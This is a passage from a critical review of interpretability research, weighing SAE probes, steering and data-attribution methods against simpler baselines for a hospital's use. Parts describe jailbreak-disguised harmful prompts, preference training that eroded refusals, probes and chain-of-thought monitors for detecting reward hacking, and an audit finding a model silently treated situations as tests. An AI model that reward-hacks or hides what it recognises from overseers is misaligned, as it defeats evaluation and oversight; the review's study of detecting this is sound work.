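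The researchers had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 percent, and flipped up to half of the labels. They also tested probes on altered text, such as translations. SAE probes did not improve results on average in any of these conditions. In one failure, a feature for the phrase "living room" scored an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

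An earlier report by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Their probes used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, while the probes above read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this method on 60 datasets, the SAE probes beat the ordinary last-token probes 19.6 percent of the time. That share fell to 8.7 percent when they let the ordinary probes draw on every token, using learned weights. A patient can mention an allergy at any point in a consultation, so the hospital team should also use an ordinary probe that draws on every token in this way.

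### Detecting harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in 2025 for the practical task of detecting prompts in which the user wants to do harm. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some of them disguised with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safety training). They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen.

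An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features fit the training data but did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

This is partly because the SAE loses information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations. The researchers also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help much. After this and other negative results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

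SAEs did help check the data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this before the main comparison, so the ordinary probe benefited too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written text, where the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. An ordinary probe also revealed this flaw when they ran it over general text and looked at where it responded most.

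One objection is that these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false even if SAEs found the right ones. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the 113-dataset study, the researchers also allow that some future form of SAE may prove useful. Both studies concern classification with labelled examples, so they do not contradict the gain Jing and colleagues found when they used SAE features to choose training data. They support Lamsiyah and colleagues' advice to start with an ordinary probe when the target is known.

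### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability methods can correct a model's errors in clinical triage as well as detect them. The model reads a message about a patient, decides whether it contains a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an overdose, and recommends an action. A physician wrote 200 of the 400 messages, and the other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians labelled 144 messages as hazardous and 256 as benign.

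The researchers used two models. Qwen 2.5 7B is a general model, while Steerling-8B passes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts, which a user can turn up or down. Qwen flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45 percent), and Steerling flagged 51 (35 percent).

They tried four methods:

- **Concept steering.** In Steerling, they changed the 20 concepts that differed most between detected and missed hazards.
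- **SAE steering.** They trained an SAE on layer 14 of Qwen and raised the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average strength on detected hazards, or to twice that.
- **Activation patching.** At layer 22 of Qwen, they added the average difference between detected and missed hazards. Despite the name, this is a form of steering, since it does not copy an activation from another input.
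- **Probe and vector.** They trained probes at every layer of Qwen. At layer 23, where the probe did best, they steered with another difference between detected and missed hazards, which they call a truthfulness separator vector.

The probe at layer 23 reached an AUROC of 98.2 percent. The table shows what happened when the researchers tried to change the answers. The concept results cover only the physician-written messages.

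| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| SAE features, either strength | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
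| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The strongest vector gave the best result, a net gain of 15 detections, which would raise the share of flagged hazards from 45 to 56 percent. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random vector at that strength. At strength 5, the separator vector produced a net gain of 10 detections, while a random vector produced a net loss of 6, so the direction probably mattered. Concept steering did no better than changing random concepts.

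Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards but often fails to act on it. They put this knowledge-action gap at 53 percentage points.

### How large the gap is

The 53-point gap comes from subtracting Qwen's sensitivity (45.1) from the probe's AUROC (98.2), which is a different measure. Sensitivity is the share of hazards that Qwen flags at one threshold, whereas AUROC is how often the probe ranks a hazard above a benign message. Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96.3 percent of the messages correctly, while Qwen was right on 65 hazards and 216 benign messages, or 70.3 percent, which makes the gap 26 points.

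Some of the remaining gap comes from how the researchers scored the answers. Their software searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor", but the model often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider" instead. With a refined list of phrases, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45 to 73 percent. At least 40 of the 79 answers first scored as misses therefore contained a recommendation to act.

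The probe may also have had an easier task than it seems. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 benign messages, so a classifier could do well just by recognising who wrote the text. Suppose it calls every physician-written message a hazard. It would catch 132/144 = 91.7 percent of the hazards and raise a false alarm on 68/256 = 26.6 percent of the benign messages. For a yes-or-no classifier, this gives

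AUROC = (0.917 + 1 − 0.266)/2 ≈ 0.83

without any medical knowledge. The paper reports the model's own answers separately for the two sources, but it gives the probe's AUROC only for all 400 messages together.

The source of the text cannot explain the whole result, though. The 144 hazard and 256 benign messages form 36,864 hazard-benign pairs, and an AUROC of 0.982 means that the probe ranks about 664 of them wrongly. The physician wrote both messages in 8,976 pairs. Even if all 664 errors were among these, the probe would still rank about 93 percent of them correctly. For the 2,256 pairs in which both messages are real, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 71 percent. Only 12 of the real messages are hazards, so the study provides little evidence of how well the probe would work on real messages.

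The probe also may not depend much on the model's processing. It already scored 0.964 at the lowest layer, where activations still mostly reflect the individual words. A word-counting classifier might do nearly as well, as one did in AxBench, but the paper does not include that baseline. The result shows that the messages contain enough information to learn the physicians' labels. It is weaker evidence that the model had made the same judgement and failed to act on it.

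Pooling the two sources also makes the model's own answers look more accurate. On the physician-written messages, Qwen flagged 47 percent of the hazards but also 32 percent of the benign cases. The correlation between its answers and the labels was 0.13 for the physician-written messages and 0.10 for the real ones, but 0.28 when the two were pooled.

### Weaknesses in the correction tests

Basu and colleagues argue that the scoring problem does not bias the steering results, because it affects steered and unsteered answers equally. But they computed the separator vector from the cases that the original phrase list counted as detected and missed. The vector might therefore push the model from "contact the patient's provider" towards "call your doctor", which would count as a correction although the advice is the same. They also tested the vector on the cases they had computed it from. They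 do not report how steering affected the 256 benign messages, so the 15 extra detections may have come with more false alarms.

The SAE experiment is a poor test of SAEs in general. The researchers trained 16,384 features on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four tokens per feature, all from the same 400 messages. On average, 1,455 features were active on each token, which is not very sparse. Of the 16,384 features, 3,695 were significantly associated with hazards. With so many, there is little reason to think the chosen 20 stood for anything specific.

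It is also odd that the SAE intervention changed nothing, even at double strength. The researchers attribute this to later layers compensating for the change. But a software error that prevented the intervention from running would give the same result. They could have ruled this out by using the same code to steer a behaviour known to respond.

Steerling's answers in the concept experiment seem to have been unstable. After the researchers switched off random concepts, it flagged 31 percent of the hazards it had previously missed and 38 percent of those it had previously caught, so its new answers depended only weakly on its old ones. The baseline answers were sampled randomly, so rerunning the model with no intervention might also have changed many of them.

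The study provides little evidence about ordinary alternatives. The researchers tested a prompt on Steerling with an added sentence asking the model to watch for signs of urgency, such as medication interactions and allergic reactions. But the paper shows the share of misses this corrected only as a bar in a chart, without stating the number, and leaves prompting out of its main comparison. It reports no prompt test for Qwen.

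The researchers did not fine-tune a model on the labels either, though they suggest it for future work. This is the most important missing baseline, because the probe learned from those same labels. A fair test would train a LoRA on four fifths of the messages, test it on the remaining fifth, and rotate through all five parts, as the researchers did for the probe. If the LoRA flagged nearly all hazards with few false alarms, nobody would need to steer the model. The researchers also suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a person, which the hospital could do without correcting the model.

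### Steering against a majority vote on medical questions

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, avoided some of these problems by using multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score. Liu studied cases in which Llama-3.1-8B usually answers a medical exam question correctly but sometimes reasons its way to a wrong answer. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6 percent accuracy, compared with 66.7 percent for always guessing the more common category.

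Liu then tried 29 versions of fixed steering on 1,273 test questions and found no reliable improvement. The same code successfully steered refusals, so the intervention was working. The table compares the main results, with changes measured relative to each method's own baseline.

| Method | Answers generated per question | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering against the specific type of error | 1 | −0.2 |
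| Steering along a direction shared by all errors | 1 | −12.1 |
| Learned nonlinear edit | 1 | +2.8 |
| Best of ten prompts | 1 | +0.6 |
| Probe chooses among ten answers | 10 | +5.3 |
| Majority vote of ten answers | 10 | +7.4 |

The failure may have occurred because the direction that marks these errors overlaps heavily with directions the model needs for the task. When Liu removed that direction from the activations, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while removing random directions changed it by only 0.3 points on average. The learned edit did better. It corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 correct ones wrong. The edit is a small network trained on correct and incorrect answers, so it resembles fine-tuning more than fixed steering, but Liu did not test LoRA.

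The majority vote needs no access to activations and gave the largest gain, but it takes ten times as much compute. The probe takes less compute and can help decide which answers to trust. When the model answered only the 60 percent of questions with the highest probe confidence, accuracy rose by 5.5 points. The probe's AUROC for identifying correct answers was 0.61 on the test set, compared with 0.57 for the best of five simple uncertainty measures. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.64, but asking for it changed the answers and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

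Newer models may have a smaller gap between knowledge and action. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested leading models on cancer treatment decisions. In 3.1 to 9.1 percent of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning named the correct next step but the final decision did not follow it. This measure covers only a model's written output, so a probe might find a larger gap. A model with a small gap can still make poor decisions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, but it committed to an action more readily than the other models, and the action was often wrong.

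### Sparse autoencoders trained on medical text

The SAE in the triage study was weak, so a better medical one might help. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma-2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical text, roughly 800 times as many as in the triage study. They argue that an SAE has a limited number of features, and that one trained on general text uses most of them for common patterns that have little to do with medicine.

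On medical text, their SAEs reproduced 15 to 20 percent more of the variance in the activations than Google's general SAEs of the same size. Their features also looked more useful. One responded to infectious mononucleosis and another to fractures of the femur, while the examples from a general SAE included features for "often" and for "a" and "an".

An SAE trained on medical text should reproduce medical text better, so the first result is not surprising. The researchers also scored the features' labels on the same dataset they used for training. About 94 percent of its examples come from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, so the features might be less useful on recorded consultations.

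O'Neill and colleagues say in their discussion that steering with these features gives more precise control over the model, but they describe no steering experiment and do not measure accuracy on any medical task. They name tests of the practical benefits as future work. Their results give a hospital that needs an SAE good reason to prefer a medical one, but do not show that the hospital's model would write better notes.

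### A medical model that overuses the label "jargon"

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compares the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, and UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text, on two tasks. In the first, the model chooses the right definition of a term from a health record out of five options. In the second, it says whether a term counts as jargon in its context, so guessing would score 50 percent.

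To find out which components were responsible for the answers, they split the model's output into contributions from each attention head and feed-forward block:

output = Σ w_j c_j

where c_j is the direct contribution of component j to the score of each answer option, and w_j is normally 1. They then trained only the weights w_j on examples of each task and tested the result on new ones.

| Model | Definitions (%) | Definitions, reweighted (%) | Jargon or not (%) | Jargon or not, reweighted (%) |
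|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 76.1 | 76.9 | 58.8 | 57.8 |
| Medical | 74.1 | 74.2 | 53.1 | 56.1 |

The general model did better on both tasks before any reweighting. The study covers only one pair of models, and the researchers did not control how UltraMedical was trained, so it does not show that medical fine-tuning always harms a model. Mostly the same components mattered in both models, but UltraMedical gave more weight to a few that favour the answer "jargon". It labelled ordinary words such as "tablet" as jargon.

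Reweighting raised the medical model's accuracy at identifying jargon by a statistically significant 3.0 points. This closed about half of the gap to the general model, although the paper's abstract describes the gap as closed. The gain on definitions was only 0.1 points.

A simpler correction might have worked just as well. UltraMedical made 368 errors that the general model avoided, and in 367 of them it called an ordinary term jargon. Keng and Sun could have required a higher score for the answer "jargon" and chosen the cut-off using the 1,200 examples they used to train the weights. This would change one number and require no analysis of components, but they do not report trying it. Switching to the general model would gain 5.7 points on this task and 2.0 on definitions without any training.

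## What model developers and interpretability companies report

Some companies have described how they used interpretability on real training runs. These reports can show that a method works with real data at full scale, but they rarely show that it beats the best alternative at equal cost.

The most detailed case comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company that worked with the open models and training data of the research institute Ai2. Both have an interest in the result, because Goodfire is building the method into its commercial platform, Silico, and Ai2 uses its own account, *How Goodfire used Ai2's open post-training stack to trace unwanted model behavior* (September 2026), to promote its policy of publishing everything. Both accounts are based on the research in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), which is more cautious than either.

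### Predicting what preference data will teach

The work concerns preference training, which usually follows fine-tuning on example answers. Each training example has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Ai2's preference dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 such examples. The hospital could build a smaller set by asking clinicians which of two draft notes they prefer. But if clinicians tended to choose shorter drafts, the model might learn to leave things out.

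Bhalla and colleagues looked for such unintended lessons before training. They ran both answers of each pair through an SAE and grouped features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters. Within a cluster, a feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1 percent of the tokens in the preferred answer but not in the rejected one, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise. The average over the cluster is u. The researchers also sorted the pairs into 512 groups with similar content and calculated

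Δ = (average u inside the group) − (average u outside it)

Suppose a cluster has ten features for refusals. If six of them are active only in the rejected answer and one only in the preferred answer, u is −0.5 for that pair. If u averages −0.3 for requests that pose as crime fiction and −0.1 for all other pairs, Δ is −0.2. This predicts that training will weaken refusals of such requests in particular. Subtracting the average for all other pairs removes effects common to the whole dataset, such as preferred answers being longer.

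The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after. The predictions explained most of the variation in how much each cluster changed (R² = 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). A second version of the method, for effects limited to one kind of prompt, reached an R² of 0.58. Many of those kinds of prompt each make up only about 0.1 percent of the data, or about 260 pairs.

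The training method and the test design both make an R² of 0.9 less surprising. DPO pushes the model from the rejected answers towards the preferred ones, so features that are more common in the preferred answers should become more common in the model's own. The researchers also took their test prompts from Dolci and used SAE features both to make the prediction and to measure the outcome. Counting refusal phrases, links and bold text in the two sets of answers might predict many of the same changes. Goodfire's customer-facing post about the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, argues that a language model reading the dataset would have to guess what training will teach, whereas an SAE can measure it. The paper's main text does not test this claim.

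The method found behaviours that few people would think to test for. One group of preference pairs had prompts for stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. The preferred answers included the scene and the rejected ones were refusals, and after DPO the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. Training on another group taught the model to praise users who asked nonsensical questions about physics, although general tests of flattery had shown almost no change. The hospital could use a similar search to check whether clinicians' preferred drafts omit allergies in a particular type of consultation.

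### Tracing lost refusals and repairing them

Preference training on Dolci improved the models' general performance but also made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. Ai2 reports that Goodfire traced part of this change to specific training pairs in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused. Many of these requests were framed as fiction. In one test, a user asked for help with a thriller in which a character illegally modifies a handgun. The model refused before preference training and tried to help afterwards.

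Some of the change was welcome, because the models also refused fewer harmless requests after DPO. A good fix therefore had to restore refusals of harmful requests without restoring the others. Bhalla and colleagues tested four kinds of fix:

- **Data filtering** removes pairs, or single tokens, in which an unwanted concept explains the preference.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, so the model has less reason to learn it as a general habit.
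- **Activation steering** pushes the activations towards the concept during training, for the same reason.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the concept from the reward.

In DPO, a correction of this kind goes inside the loss for each pair:

L = −log σ(βm + λa)

Here m is how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer, a is how much more the preferred answer expresses the unwanted concept, and β and λ are constants. The pair's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ(βm + λa). At the start of training m is 0, so this factor is 0.5 without a correction. If λa is 2, the factor falls to 0.12, and the pair has only about a quarter of the effect.

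The researchers first tested the fixes on behaviours they had deliberately trained into the model. They altered about 5 percent of the training data to make the model bring up goblins, and it did so in about half of its answers to unrelated prompts. All four fixes made this much less common. The table shows the results for behaviours that came from the original data.

| Unwanted behaviour | Result of the best fixes |
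|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | More refusals, with much of the accuracy gain from DPO kept |
| Heavy formatting, such as bold text and emojis | Close to the level before DPO, mostly with little loss of accuracy |
| Invented links on sensitive topics | Fewer, but still more than before DPO |
| Flattery about physics, questionable fan fiction, naming the benchmark a question came from | Less on average, but the differences were not statistically significant |

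The researchers tested how four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters handled harmful requests. Only reward shaping fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without also raising refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so they dropped it from these results. Steering worked better once they applied it to the rejected answers instead of the preferred ones.

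The three accounts differ on what happened to the intended gains. Goodfire describes a performance boost similar to that of ordinary DPO, and Ai2 says the fixes were designed to preserve the broader gains. The paper reports that reward shaping kept "much of" the improvement in accuracy. But when the researchers used reward shaping to make a model more playful, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to λ, the strength of the shaping.

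The fixes for formatting often affected more than their target. A correction aimed only at bold text, for example, could also reduce tables and emojis. SAE features were more precise than linear probes but reduced the formatting less. The researchers measured formatting by searching the answers for the relevant symbols. A developer could use the same search to clean the training data, but the researchers did not include this simple filter in their comparison.

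Even after a text search to filter out the questionable fan fiction, DPO made the model somewhat more inclined to write it. The earlier fine-tuning data contained many more such examples. A team that wants to remove a behaviour may therefore have to search the data from every stage of training.

### A comparison with simpler filters

An earlier Goodfire study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), did test ordinary alternatives. Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B, an older Ai2 model. After DPO, the model often complied with a harmful request if the user added a formatting instruction such as a word limit, but still refused the same request without one.

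They collected 150 prompts that the model had refused before DPO and answered afterwards. For each prompt, they subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, then averaged the differences across prompts to get one direction. They did the same subtraction for the preferred and rejected answers in each of the 378,000 training pairs and ranked the pairs by how closely the result matched this direction. After changing the data, they repeated the DPO training and tested the model on 120 new prompts.

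| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful answers | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | No loss in mathematics or instruction following |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in the highest-ranked pairs | 78% | Small loss in mathematics |
| Remove all data from the four worst source models | 84% | No loss in mathematics |

Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with a random-selection control, a gradient-based method, and a language-model judge that ranked pairs by how much more toxic the preferred answer was. The probe did best when they removed 30,000 pairs, but the judge and the gradient method both beat it at the fewest pairs they tried removing. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge.

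The $30 does not include the cost of building the probe. To find their 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 candidates and sampled 100 answers to each from each of two versions of the model, both with and without the formatting instruction. A language model scored all 3.2 million answers. The judge scored about 756,000 answers for $500, so at the same price per answer, scoring for the search would have cost about $2,100. A smaller search might have been enough, and the probe is cheap to reuse on new data, but for a single use the judge was probably cheaper.

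The judge was also given less information than the probe, which was built from examples of the exact behaviour, while the judge scored only toxicity. Adding a term for instruction following did not help, but a judge given some of the 150 examples might have done better. The most effective change needs little interpretability. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and a team could find the worst models by counting how often each one's harmful answers were marked as preferred. If the hospital's example notes come from several clinics, it could first compare how often each clinic's notes omit an allergy.

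Refusals may also be an unusually easy target for filtering. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes experiments on a smaller version of the fine-tuning stage for OLMo 3 7B. Many broad behaviours still appeared when the model trained only on a narrow part of the data, such as coding examples, with refusal the main exception. The post's best guess is that fine-tuning brings out the other behaviours by making the model act like an assistant, so no small set of examples is responsible.

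### Diagnosis during training and before release

Reward hacking occurs when a model in reinforcement learning learns to earn a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by copying a solution from memory. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50 to 96 percent of runs, depending on the task and model, for three leading open models on three sets of agent tasks. Goodfire computed a direction from simple artificial coding examples and built probes to detect the behaviour. The direction also responds to ordinary web text about cheating, such as a passage on computers designed to do well only on speed tests.

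Goodfire compared the probes with language models that monitor the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. It reports that the probes catch cases these text monitors miss and generalize well beyond their training data. To judge the gain, a developer would also need to know how many cases only the text monitors catch and how many false alarms each method raises. Accuracy alone could mislead, because where 96 percent of runs involve reward hacking, a monitor that flags every run is right 96 percent of the time. Goodfire proposes using the probes to pause training runs and find faulty tasks, but says it is still researching how much this would reduce reward hacking.

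Anthropic used interpretability to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In the audit, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers checked their findings with independent methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents outperformed baselines. That comparison supports using the tool for diagnosis, but it did not measure whether developers then built a better model.

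### Demand from OpenAI and evidence from domain users

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as one of four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards. Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

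OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. This is strong evidence that a leading developer wants better diagnostic tools, but not that Goodfire's tools improve models, since a company may pay for a promising method before anyone knows how well it works.

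The hospital team would learn more from a similar organisation that had measured its error rate before and after using an interpretability method, with nothing else changed. Goodfire works with the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, but on models of DNA, to discover what those models have learned about genes and disease. Bhalla and colleagues cite a 2025 Goodfire report on a system at the Japanese company Rakuten that uses SAE probes to detect personal data. That is closer to everyday business use, but monitoring text is a different task from adapting a model. Of the clinical studies described earlier, the triage experiment comes closest to a before-and-after measure, but it used stored messages instead of a working service.

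In the large review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. The review covers knowledge editing, steering and monitoring as practical uses. They write that it is unclear whether current interpretability methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle poorly. They list when mechanistic understanding is necessary as one of the field's open problems, and they count taking resources from other work as one of its risks.
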